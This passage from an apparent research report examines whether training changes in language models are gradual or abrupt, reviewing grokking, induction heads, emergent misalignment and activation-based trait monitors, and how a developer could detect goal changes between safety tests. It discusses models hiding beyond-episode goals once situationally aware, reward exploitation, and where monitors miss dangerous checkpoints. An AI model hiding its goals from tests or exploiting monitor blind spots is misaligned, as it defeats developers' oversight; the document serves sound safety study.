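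The coarse score still matters when a finer one is available. If a harmful plan has 30 steps and fails when any of them goes wrong, an agent whose reliability per step rises from 0.90 to 0.98 goes from completing the plan in 4% of attempts to 55%. The harm depends on how often the plan is completed, even if reliability per step rose smoothly. The developer should therefore set the tolerance e in terms of completed plans and use reliability per step to predict them. This requires accurate measurement, because near 0.98 a change of only 0.3 percentage points per step moves the completion rate by about 5 points.

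### Jumps that remain under a finer score

Later work supports this explanation for some abilities and disputes it for others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is closer to the interpolation problem because it follows checkpoints from within training runs. It reports their accuracy, the probability they gave the correct choice, and their Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval, two large sets of multiple-choice questions. All three measures stayed near the level of random guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value and then began to improve, so the tipping point remained even under the latter two measures, which are continuous.

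The horizontal axis in that comparison, however, is pretraining loss, which falls slowly once training is well under way. A sharp bend at a particular loss could still spread over many thousands of training steps. The result is good evidence that a continuous score can stay flat as a change approaches, but much weaker evidence that the change is fast compared with the gap between two tests.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of thresholded scores and uses several continuous measures, including word length, vocabulary and KL divergence. These measures jumped at the same time, which the paper interprets as a real reorganisation of the model. An artefact of one score is unlikely to appear in all of them. But the measures all describe the same model, so they are not fully independent, and one moderate change could move several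 at once.

A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describes another way a smooth average can mislead. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without, so the average over many runs changes gradually while individual runs do not. This matters because a developer has to make a claim about one particular run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

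Finer measurement can reveal jumps that an average hides. For example, if a model's answer to each of 100 test prompts switches from "coins now" to "coins later" in a single step, and the switches are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the average share of "coins later" answers rises by one percentage point every ten steps, although no single answer changes gradually.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that the smooth loss curves of language models hide many changes of this kind. Their method tracks the loss on each example separately and divides each change in that loss among different directions in which the parameters moved. They then group the examples whose loss changed at a similar time along the same direction, assuming that these examples depend on the same skill.

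They tried this on a model learning to add two three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them by the position of the digit being predicted. Grouping them by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves had hidden. They also found interpretable groups in English text.

Their formula for dating a breakthrough finds the point where the curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, so the formula can't show how abrupt the change was, and readers have to judge that from the curves. Even so, the work weakens the simple claim that finer measurement makes change look more gradual. Replacing a right-or-wrong grade with a probability tends to smooth a curve, but splitting an average into single prompts tends to make it rougher. A developer interpolating g should therefore keep the results for each prompt, because a complete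 switch on one prompt would barely move an average over several hundred.

### Grokking and the trigonometric network

The strongest support for gradual change comes from small networks that researchers have fully reverse-engineered. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small two-layer transformer to fill in tables of arithmetic operations, such as division modulo 97. The network saw numbers only as unrelated symbols. They trained it on half the table and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps it was almost perfect on the training half. On the test half it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. They called this delayed success "grokking".

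These figures mainly show that the network generalised late, although grokking has become a standard example of a sudden jump. The rise itself could have taken hundreds of thousands of steps. Its timing was also very sensitive to the amount of training data. On one task, when the training set covered 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. A developer could not have assumed that a jump would come at the same step in a slightly different run.

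Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network of this kind computed its answers. The network had a single layer and learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers.

The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), as if a were the position of a hand on a dial, and does the same for b. It then combines the two using the standard identities

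cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb),

which together give the angle for a + b. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. For any single k, some wrong answers score almost as highly. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the right answer.

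Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been adding noise.

They then built two measures that they could apply to earlier checkpoints:

- Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output and deletes the rest. It is low once the trigonometric method can solve the task alone.
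- Excluded loss deletes only the five frequencies and tests the network on its training examples. Memorised answers survive this deletion fairly well because they are spread over many frequencies, so a high value means the network has come to depend on the trigonometric method.

Each update used the whole training set, so each pass through the data was one training step. The measures divide the run into three phases.

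| Phase | Training steps | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually builds the general method while it still relies on memorised answers. Weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights, favours the general method because that method needs smaller weights. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes the memorised answers, and performance on unseen pairs improves only then.

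A tester would have found accuracy on unseen pairs equally poor at steps 2,000 and 9,000. The interpolation premise would have been true of that accuracy throughout the gap, even though the network built most of a new algorithm in that time. Excluded loss would have revealed the change and given some reason to expect a different result at the next test. A similar measure for goals would be very valuable, since it might change while the model's answers still looked the same.

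Nanda and colleagues also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, and this internal measure rose sharply during cleanup rather than gradually. A developer who looks inside the network therefore also has to choose the right quantity to measure. The researchers could do so in this case because they understood the algorithm.

### Hidden progress on a harder search problem

In grokking, the network first memorises its data, but Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found similar hidden progress in networks that had nothing to memorise because they received fresh data at every step. They trained the networks to learn a sparse parity. The input is a string of, say, 50 bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s among 3 particular bits is even or odd. The network has to learn which 3 bits matter, and a guess that gets even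 one of them wrong does no better than a coin toss.

Most of the networks that Barak and colleagues trained made no visible progress for a long time and then improved rapidly. They give several reasons to reject the explanation that training was searching at random until it happened on the right bits, in which case there would have been nothing to measure beforehand. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but no network did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mostly on the network's initial parameters and much less on which random examples it then saw.

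They explain mathematically that the average gradient is slightly different for the bits that matter, so each update slightly strengthens those bits' influence. For a simplified network, they prove that the error can stay at 49% or higher for almost all of the time before gradient descent succeeds, where guessing gives 50%. Progress is steady but has almost no effect on the error until near the end.

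Two of their network designs had no plateau, and their error fell in a roughly straight line from the start. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) likewise produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute grokking to how the training and test losses depend on the overall size of the weights. How sudden a change looks therefore depends on the training setup as well as the task. A developer who has classified a behaviour as gradual can't rely on that after changing the optimiser or the size of the initial weights.

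### Why a measure found afterwards gives little warning

Nanda and colleagues could define restricted loss only after training had finished, because it requires knowing which five frequencies the final network uses. They say they could not have predicted when the transition would happen. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work on a one-layer network trained on one task, and the measures are specific to that task.

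Most research on early signs of change has the same problem. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all of it is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, find a quantity that tracks it, and then calculate that quantity for the saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues mention language models in which attention patterns that follow grammar formed before grammar test scores improved, so early signs can precede a change outside arithmetic too. But they say no one has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

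Finding a smooth measure after a jump is also too easy, because anyone who searches hundreds of internal quantities will find some that rose steadily beforehand by chance. To support interpolation, the developer would have to name the measure before the run, state the range in which it implies that g is low, and then show that the prediction holds on runs not used to choose the measure.

Barez and colleagues describe a study by Abahana and colleagues (2026) that predicts whether a model will later exploit its reward, using signs such as the reward model's uncertainty and how far the model has drifted. The predictions scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is accurate enough to help decide which checkpoints to examine first, but not for a safety argument to treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing had happened.

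### Monitoring traits during fine-tuning

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to find a finer measure of a disposition. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Their monitor reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

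They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions telling the model to show it and five telling it to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. To get a direction for the trait, they subtracted the average activation under the second set of instructions from the average under the first. They fixed these directions before fine-tuning began. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far its average activation had moved along each direction, which gave seven numbers per checkpoint.

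To interpret the seven numbers, they needed examples of misaligned models, so they fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets and had GPT-4o grade each checkpoint's answers. For each model, they then fitted a predictor that estimates the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the rate was above 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues then tested the monitor on three new datasets, with 468 checkpoints from 36 runs. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, or 1.8%, and raised 5 false alarms on the other 251, all in runs that later became dangerous. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 468 overstates the amount of evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, the 95% interval for the miss rate was 0.4% to 3.6%, which is still low.

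The choice of directions mattered. The monitor missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven traits with little connection to alignment, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used random directions. A monitor based only on the overall size of the change in the weights missed about half. This is another problem for arguments based on update size, because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to which way behaviour has moved.

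Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, 4 triggered the monitor's alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6%, 16 at the same checkpoint, and 4 afterwards. The median warning was therefore zero steps. This suggests that the activations mostly change at the same time as the behaviour, whereas excluded loss changed before it.

The monitor could still help with interpolation. It needs no written answers or grader, so a developer could take readings at many checkpoints between two full tests. These readings would probably reveal an excursion that lasted for hundreds of steps, but they might miss a brief or mild one. In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The monitor missed six dangerous checkpoints, all with true rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, just above the threshold. A short excursion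 might consist almost entirely of checkpoints this close to the threshold.

### Where the trait monitor breaks down

The seven numbers are more informative than any single summary of them. Most of the movement lay along one main axis, but distance along this axis is inadequate as the finer measure m. Two runs on the same Llama model moved almost equally far along it and ended with very different misalignment rates, 4.0% after training on insecure code and 29.2% after training on subtle misinformation, so no curve from that distance to g can fit both. The full set of seven numbers does separate the two runs, but a developer who had seen only runs like the first would have had no reason to suspect that the distance was inadequate.

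The training method also affects how gradual the drift is. The main experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In those runs, the drift built up over roughly 60 steps. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights (full fine-tuning), the size of the drift had levelled off by step 10. With readings every ten steps, the whole rise falls between the first two. Readings at every step might also show a smooth curve there, but the developer would have to know in advance to take them. Monitors fitted to the LoRA runs also missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning.

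The monitor's performance also depended heavily on whether its training data included similar cases. When trained without any datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues also withheld the extreme-sports data, the only other dataset that had made all four models clearly misaligned, it missed 68%. The standard version missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on runs that began with a misaligned model, and refitting did not solve this.

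Related monitors use fewer directions or read the weights instead. A persona vector is a single activation direction for a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy. Software can extract the vector from a written description of the trait. According to Barez and colleagues, movement along these vectors correlates strongly with personality changes during fine-tuning, and developers can use the vectors to flag training data likely to cause such changes. As a comparison, Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from one such vector for "evil". It missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe ones.

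They also cite work by Fierro and Roger (2026) on steering models by adding and subtracting changes in their weights. Developers could use the same arithmetic to monitor training. They would fine-tune one copy of a model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, take the difference between the two sets of weights, and check whether a training run is moving in that direction. This would require no test prompts, but it would still depend on choosing the right trait.

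### What a measure of beyond-episode goals would need

None of the seven traits concerns how far into the future a model's goals extend. Power-seeking is the closest, but a model might seek power only because it helps with the task in the current episode. A developer could build a more relevant direction from instructions to care about coins after the episode and instructions to care only about coins during it. That direction would represent how the model responds to being told to have such a goal. To find out whether a goal learned through training would move the activations the same way, the developer would need examples of models that had learned one.

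Reliable examples are harder to get for a hidden goal than for emergent misalignment, where the model gives bad advice openly and a grader can count it. The coin trade gives trustworthy labels only until the model becomes situationally aware. A monitor fitted to labels from after that point could learn to treat the internal signs of a hidden goal as signs of no goal. The developer therefore has to fit the monitor on early checkpoints, or on models deliberately trained to have the goal, and hope it still works on a later model that has far more knowledge. Nghiem and colleagues leave deliberately hidden behaviour and awareness of evaluation to future work, and they don't know whether their results hold for reinforcement learning.

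A change in ability could also make behaviour jump while a measure of goals barely moves. Suppose a model has always valued coins without any time limit, but doesn't yet understand that the world continues after its episode. When it learns this, it may start accepting the trade almost at once. A monitor for changes in the model's values would detect nothing, because only the model's knowledge changed.

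*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats an ability as the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ, so a small shift in Z can cause a large change in what an observer sees. If a model hides its goal whenever it expects hiding to serve the goal better than acting openly, a slight increase in its estimate of the chance of detection could change its policy. In the coin example, the developer knows that the answer flips when the log-odds reach zero, because the log-odds come from the answers themselves. For an internal measure of goals, nobody knows τ in advance, so a developer could watch m rise for thousands of steps without knowing whether the next hundred would change the model's behaviour.

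A cautious developer could set the limit for m below the lowest value at which a model misbehaved in any earlier run, and fully test the saved checkpoints whenever m exceeded that limit. Barez and colleagues outline a similar procedure, in which the developer fixes the acceptable range and the response before training starts, and they say that no published system implements all of it at scale. The runs needed to set such a limit already exist for emergent misalignment, but someone would first have to produce them for beyond-episode goals.

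## The view that training passes through fast transitions

On the third view, networks learn in stages. A behaviour hardly changes for long periods, then changes a great deal during much shorter ones, whose timing is hard to predict. Most gaps between tests may well include no rapid change, but the developer can't assume this of any particular gap.

The view requires only that the transition width, the number of training steps in which a behaviour goes from rare to common, is small compared with the gap between tests, so transitions needn't be instantaneous. An excursion consists of two transitions, one in each direction, so it fits between two tests only if the gap is longer than both widths together. A developer who knew the shortest possible width would therefore know how closely to space the tests.

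### Induction heads

The best-documented transition happens early in pretraining. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformer language models through training. It measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, by comparing each model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th.

In models with more than one layer, the loss at the later position was at first less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) lower than at the earlier one. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of the run. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. For the large models, this window was perhaps 1–2% of training.

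Induction heads formed in the same window. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Ilse Brandt" has appeared in a story, the head makes "Brandt" more likely the next time "Ilse" appears. This takes two heads in different layers. The first records which token came before each token, and the second uses that record to find the match.

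Olsson and colleagues had several reasons to think that the new structure caused the new ability:

- Models with a single layer can't form the pair of heads, and they never developed much in-context learning.
- When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models too, and it appeared earlier in deeper ones.
- In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

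For large models the evidence is only correlational, and the researchers had just 15 checkpoints for each model. A change that took a hundred steps would therefore look the same as one that took the whole interval between two checkpoints.

### Grammar in a masked language model

In the second well-studied case, the internal structure appeared before the ability. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with three random seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. They measured the structure by checking whether attention heads linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They measured the ability by checking whether the model preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones.

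The structure appeared abruptly and levelled off before grammatical ability began to rise sharply. Both changes fell within a steep drop in the loss that Chen and colleagues describe as "spanning 20K-30K timesteps". This could mean that the drop ran from step 20,000 to step 30,000 or that it lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps, so it lasted at least 10,000 steps. The transitions remained when the researchers used continuous scores, so the mirage argument of Schaeffer and colleagues does not explain them.

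Chen and colleagues then penalised attention between grammatically related words throughout training, and the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. This attention pattern was therefore necessary for those abilities, and a developer who monitored it would have had some warning of them. But the pattern itself appeared abruptly, and the warning would have helped only someone who already knew which attention patterns to look for.

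The timing of the interference also mattered. Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model, at least for a while, but continuing past an early transition at around step 6,000 damaged performance and kept the structure from forming properly for a long time afterwards. A few thousand early steps can affect what a model learns much later, which gives some support to Carlsmith's suggestion that an early goal could become locked in.

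### Stages in the loss landscape

In both studies, the researchers looked for a structure they already had in mind. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues tried to find stages without knowing what the model was learning. They used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour.

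Their measure, the local learning coefficient λ, describes how freely the parameters can move without raising the loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. If a model has one parameter w and its loss is w², these settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. A lower λ therefore means more freedom to move, and in this sense a simpler model. For a real network, Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ by sampling nearby settings and measuring how much higher their loss was on average.

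The theory gives a reason to expect stages. After n examples, a Bayesian learner favours the region of parameter space with the lowest value of

nℓ + λ log n,

where ℓ is the loss per example. Suppose a complex region has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ that is 10 higher. The two regions are equally favoured at about 9,100 examples. By 10,000 examples, the formula favours the complex region by about 2,700 to 1, so 10% more data is enough to turn an even contest into near certainty. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, however, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy.

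They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and placed a boundary wherever the curve of λ flattened out.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common phrases and begins to use the position of each token |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
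| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

Runs with other seeds gave similar divisions. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together before this was measurable in the model's outputs or attention patterns. A tester who looked only at behaviour would have missed this early change, just as they would have with the network that learned modular addition.

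Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A developer whose tests resembled the training data would have seen only the improvement, and safety tests could miss a change in the same way.

A period without visible changes in λ is weak evidence that a model's goals stayed the same. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce visible boundaries. A new goal that affected a few rare answers would barely alter the average loss, so it might not visibly change λ.

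### How a smooth process produces a plateau and a rise

Nothing in these results requires a break in the training process. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed this for a deep linear network, which simply multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another. In the simplest version, each feature of the data depends on two weights, a from the input to a hidden layer and b from the hidden layer to the output. The network's strength on that feature is u = ab, and s is the strength that would fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent changes the weights according to

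τ da/dt = b(s − ab),

τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where t counts training steps and τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are tiny, neither moves much. If a and b are equal, combining the two equations gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

To find the time that u takes to go from u₀ to u₁, we separate the variables and use the fact that 1/(u(s − u)) equals (1/s)(1/u + 1/(s − u)). Integrating gives

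t = (τ/2s) × ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))].

Suppose a test can detect the feature once u reaches 0.1s, and learning is nearly complete at 0.9s. The visible rise between these values takes (τ/2s) × ln 81, or about 2.2τ/s. If u starts at 0.001s, it takes about 4.6τ/s to reach 0.9s, and the visible rise takes up about half of that time. If u starts at 0.000001s, it takes about 8τ/s, and the visible rise takes up about a quarter.

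With τ/s at 1,000 steps, the tester would see nothing for about 2,400 steps in the first case or 5,800 in the second, then a rise lasting 2,200 steps in both. The feature never gains more than 0.05% of its final strength in a single step. Its log-odds, ln(u/(s − u)), increase at a constant rate throughout, as in the gradualist's gold-coin example. So the second and third views can both be true of the same run, depending on whether the developer can measure u while it is still tiny.

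Adding layers makes the rise much shorter relative to the wait. For a network with n layers of weights that all start equal, Saxe and colleagues derive

τ du/dt = n × u^(2 − 2/n) × (s − u).

The table shows how much of the time taken to reach 0.9s falls within the visible rise.

| Layers of weights | Starting at 0.001s | Starting at 0.000001s |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 95% |
| Two | 48% | 27% |
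| Very many | 1.3% | 0.001% |

All these cases use the same learning rule, and in each the strength rises smoothly throughout. But the rise takes up anywhere from 0.001% to nearly all of the time. A developer who doesn't know the mechanism behind a change therefore can't infer how long the change takes from the length of the quiet period before it.

The model also predicts that features with a larger s appear sooner, because the time is proportional to 1/s, so a network with many features learns them in succession. The model leaves out a lot, including competition between features. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network on one task but warned that this probably depends on the problem. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) notes that attempts to extend the theory to transformers have needed strong assumptions, such as initial weights close to zero. *Learning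 In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives a related explanation for transformers. The gradient can almost vanish at a partial solution, such as predicting from only the last few tokens, so training slows down there before it finds a better solution.

### Onset times across seeds and model sizes

If developers could predict when transitions happen, they could simply test more often around those times. For induction heads they largely can. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of text sequences per step) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). They found that the heads begin to form at about step

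e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, this puts the onset at about step 2,800 for a batch size of 16 and step 780 for a batch size of 512. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the onset varied little across three seeds. The claim that transitions are unpredictable therefore doesn't hold in general.

Aoyama and colleagues could fit this formula because they had seen the same transition in many runs, and a formula from one setting may fail in another. In their experiments, induction heads generally formed sooner with longer contexts. But in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a minimal artificial task, the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the context length. To explain a similar conflict with earlier work, Aoyama and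 colleagues suggest that long natural texts contain more repetition to learn from, while in an artificial task a longer context mainly makes the right token harder to find.

When Aoyama and colleagues selected training texts with more repeated word pairs, the rise became steeper but started at about the same time. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of seeds, with ten pretraining runs of 143,000 steps at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The researchers used statistics of the weights to sort the checkpoints into five states and recorded when each run changed state. The first change came at step 2,000 with every seed for the 160-million-parameter models, but its timing varied widely for the largest models, averaging step 18,000 with a spread of 22,600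 steps, even after the researchers left out two abnormal runs.

Those two runs had spikes in loss and sharp falls in accuracy. Their weights had begun to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell, which is encouraging for efforts to monitor internal quantities. But when van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict a run's final performance from its early states, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to do so reliably.

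A transition may also happen in one run and never in another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with 500 million parameters, reset the weights of its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further with 80 different seeds. When a tenth of the data consisted of multiple-choice questions, the runs split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because the models had not learned to answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A rehearsal run can therefore mislead a developer about whether a transition will happen. The experiment does not show how fast a transition is, because the researchers compared the results of training and did not date the change within each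 run.

How well one run represents another also changes during training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions became sharply more alike early on, then sharply less alike. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. A rehearsal is therefore a less reliable guide during the period of divergence.

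### Whether dense saving would catch a change in goals

Someone who accepts this evidence can still reply that the documented transitions are slow compared with how often a developer can save a copy. The models that van der Wal and colleagues studied processed about 2.1 million tokens per step. At that rate, the window for induction heads lasts about 1,200 steps, so saving every 100 steps would give about twelve copies inside it. The drop in loss that accompanied gains in grammar lasted at least 10,000 steps, and the stage in which Hoogland and colleagues saw induction heads form lasted 8,500. The models also kept these abilities once they had them, so a later test would reveal them.

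I think this reply is right about the known cases, provided that saving starts early enough. Aoyama and colleagues note that the first published checkpoint of the OLMo models came after 4 billion tokens of training, probably after induction heads had formed. If so, later checkpoints could not capture that transition, however closely they were spaced.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Researchers find transitions by comparing saved checkpoints, so they are much more likely to notice changes that are wide or lasting. Like developers, they would miss a brief excursion that began and ended between two checkpoints. Many of the reported widths also describe averages over many texts, which can hide faster changes, as Kangaslahti and colleagues argue.

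A more basic objection is that these studies concern abilities rather than goals. Almost every batch of text rewards a model for better grammar or for noticing repetition, so training steadily builds these abilities and then maintains them. Training may put no such pressure on a beyond-episode goal, which could make the goal slower to form. But a model that already understands time and can plan may need only a small adjustment to apply those abilities to a new end. In terms of the linear network, such a goal might start at 0.1s instead of 0.000001s and grow with almost no plateau first. We can't determine from the pretraining evidence which is more likely, because nobody knows what u₀ and s would be for a goal.

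Van der Wal and colleagues measured a bias that is the closest thing to a disposition in these studies. Between steps 100 and 1,000, as the models learned grammatical gender, they suddenly shifted to a strong preference for words that refer to men. This shows that a bias can change quickly while a model is gaining an ability. But the preference is a habit of word choice in a model that has barely begun training, so we can infer little from it about what a capable model would pursue.

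The evidence bears more directly on situational awareness, because that is partly an ability. If a model's understanding of its own training can develop as fast as in-context learning did, the model could go from unable to hide a goal to able to hide one in about a thousand steps. A developer who tests for awareness every 5,000 steps could get a low score at one checkpoint and a high score at the next, with no trusted measurement from the steps in between. Saving more checkpoints would help the developer find when awareness changed, but would not help them test for goals after that point.

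## How fast narrow fine-tuning changes a model's dispositions

Fine-tuning studies come closer than pretraining studies to measuring a change in goals. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were trained to write insecure code and then behaved badly on unrelated subjects. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training data to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment.

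The measured size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that a 20% misalignment rate in the original work came from eight questions the researchers chose afterwards. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The content of the training data also matters, since harmless versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026). The effect is therefore more than the general degradation that any fine-tuning can cause.

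Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to a rapid change in a model's goals that has been measured. A short period of training changes how the model uses abilities it already has, even on subjects the training data never mention. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o, the effect was largest on questions about the model's desires. On "What is your wish?", the average alignment score was 98% after training on secure code and 66% after training on insecure code. On a remark about feeling bored, the scores were 97% and 95%.

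It is still not a change of time horizon. None of the experiments below tested whether a model would give up something during an episode to get more after it. They also used supervised fine-tuning, which never rewards the consequences of an action, so it is hard to say what would count as an episode.

The model also may not be acquiring a goal at all. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data tended to draw more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models are generalising from their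 examples and have not switched to an evil character. If so, the speed of emergent misalignment measures how fast a habit can spread to new subjects, and a goal might form faster or slower.

### Six steps in a medical run

In the workshop paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 9,986 medical examples or 7,444 mathematical ones. Each dataset had a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version, for six runs in total. They tested the model unusually often, every two steps, and had GPT-4.1-mini score its answers from 0 to 100 for malice and for fabrication.

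On the misaligned medical data, malice began to appear at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the average malice score was 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong run, while it stayed near zero on normal data. In the strong run, the score rose from almost zero to nearly half of the scale in about six steps. Because these scores are averages, 47 could mean that about half of the answers were extremely malicious or that most were moderately so.

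The judge's score was continuous because Park and colleagues averaged over the probabilities that the judge gave to different numbers. The rise is therefore not simply a product of right-or-wrong grading, which is how Schaeffer and colleagues explained many jumps in ability. *Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as gradual in its abstract. That is a fair description with a reading every two steps, though the same curve would have looked like a jump with a reading every 20.

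Fabrication began rising earlier than malice, at about step 2, and Park and colleagues propose it as a warning sign. They report that it leads malice by 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps at their spacing of two steps per checkpoint. This cannot be the time between the two onsets, because malice had already begun by step 16. Based on the onsets, the lead is about 12 to 14 steps.

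The mathematics results are also inconsistent. One slide dates the onset of malice in those runs to steps 160 to 186, but another reports that malice stayed below 0.75%. The abstract supports the second slide, stating that fabrication rose but malicious behaviour did not emerge. If that is right, the late "onset" was at most a tiny movement near zero, and citing it as a slow version of the medical result would be a mistake.

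The mathematics runs weaken the case for using fabrication as a progress measure, because the fabrication score passed 60 in those runs and no malice followed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that hallucination increases with any amount of fine-tuning, harmful or not. A developer monitoring fabrication would have had some warning in the medical runs, but would also have raised false alarms in runs such as the mathematics ones.

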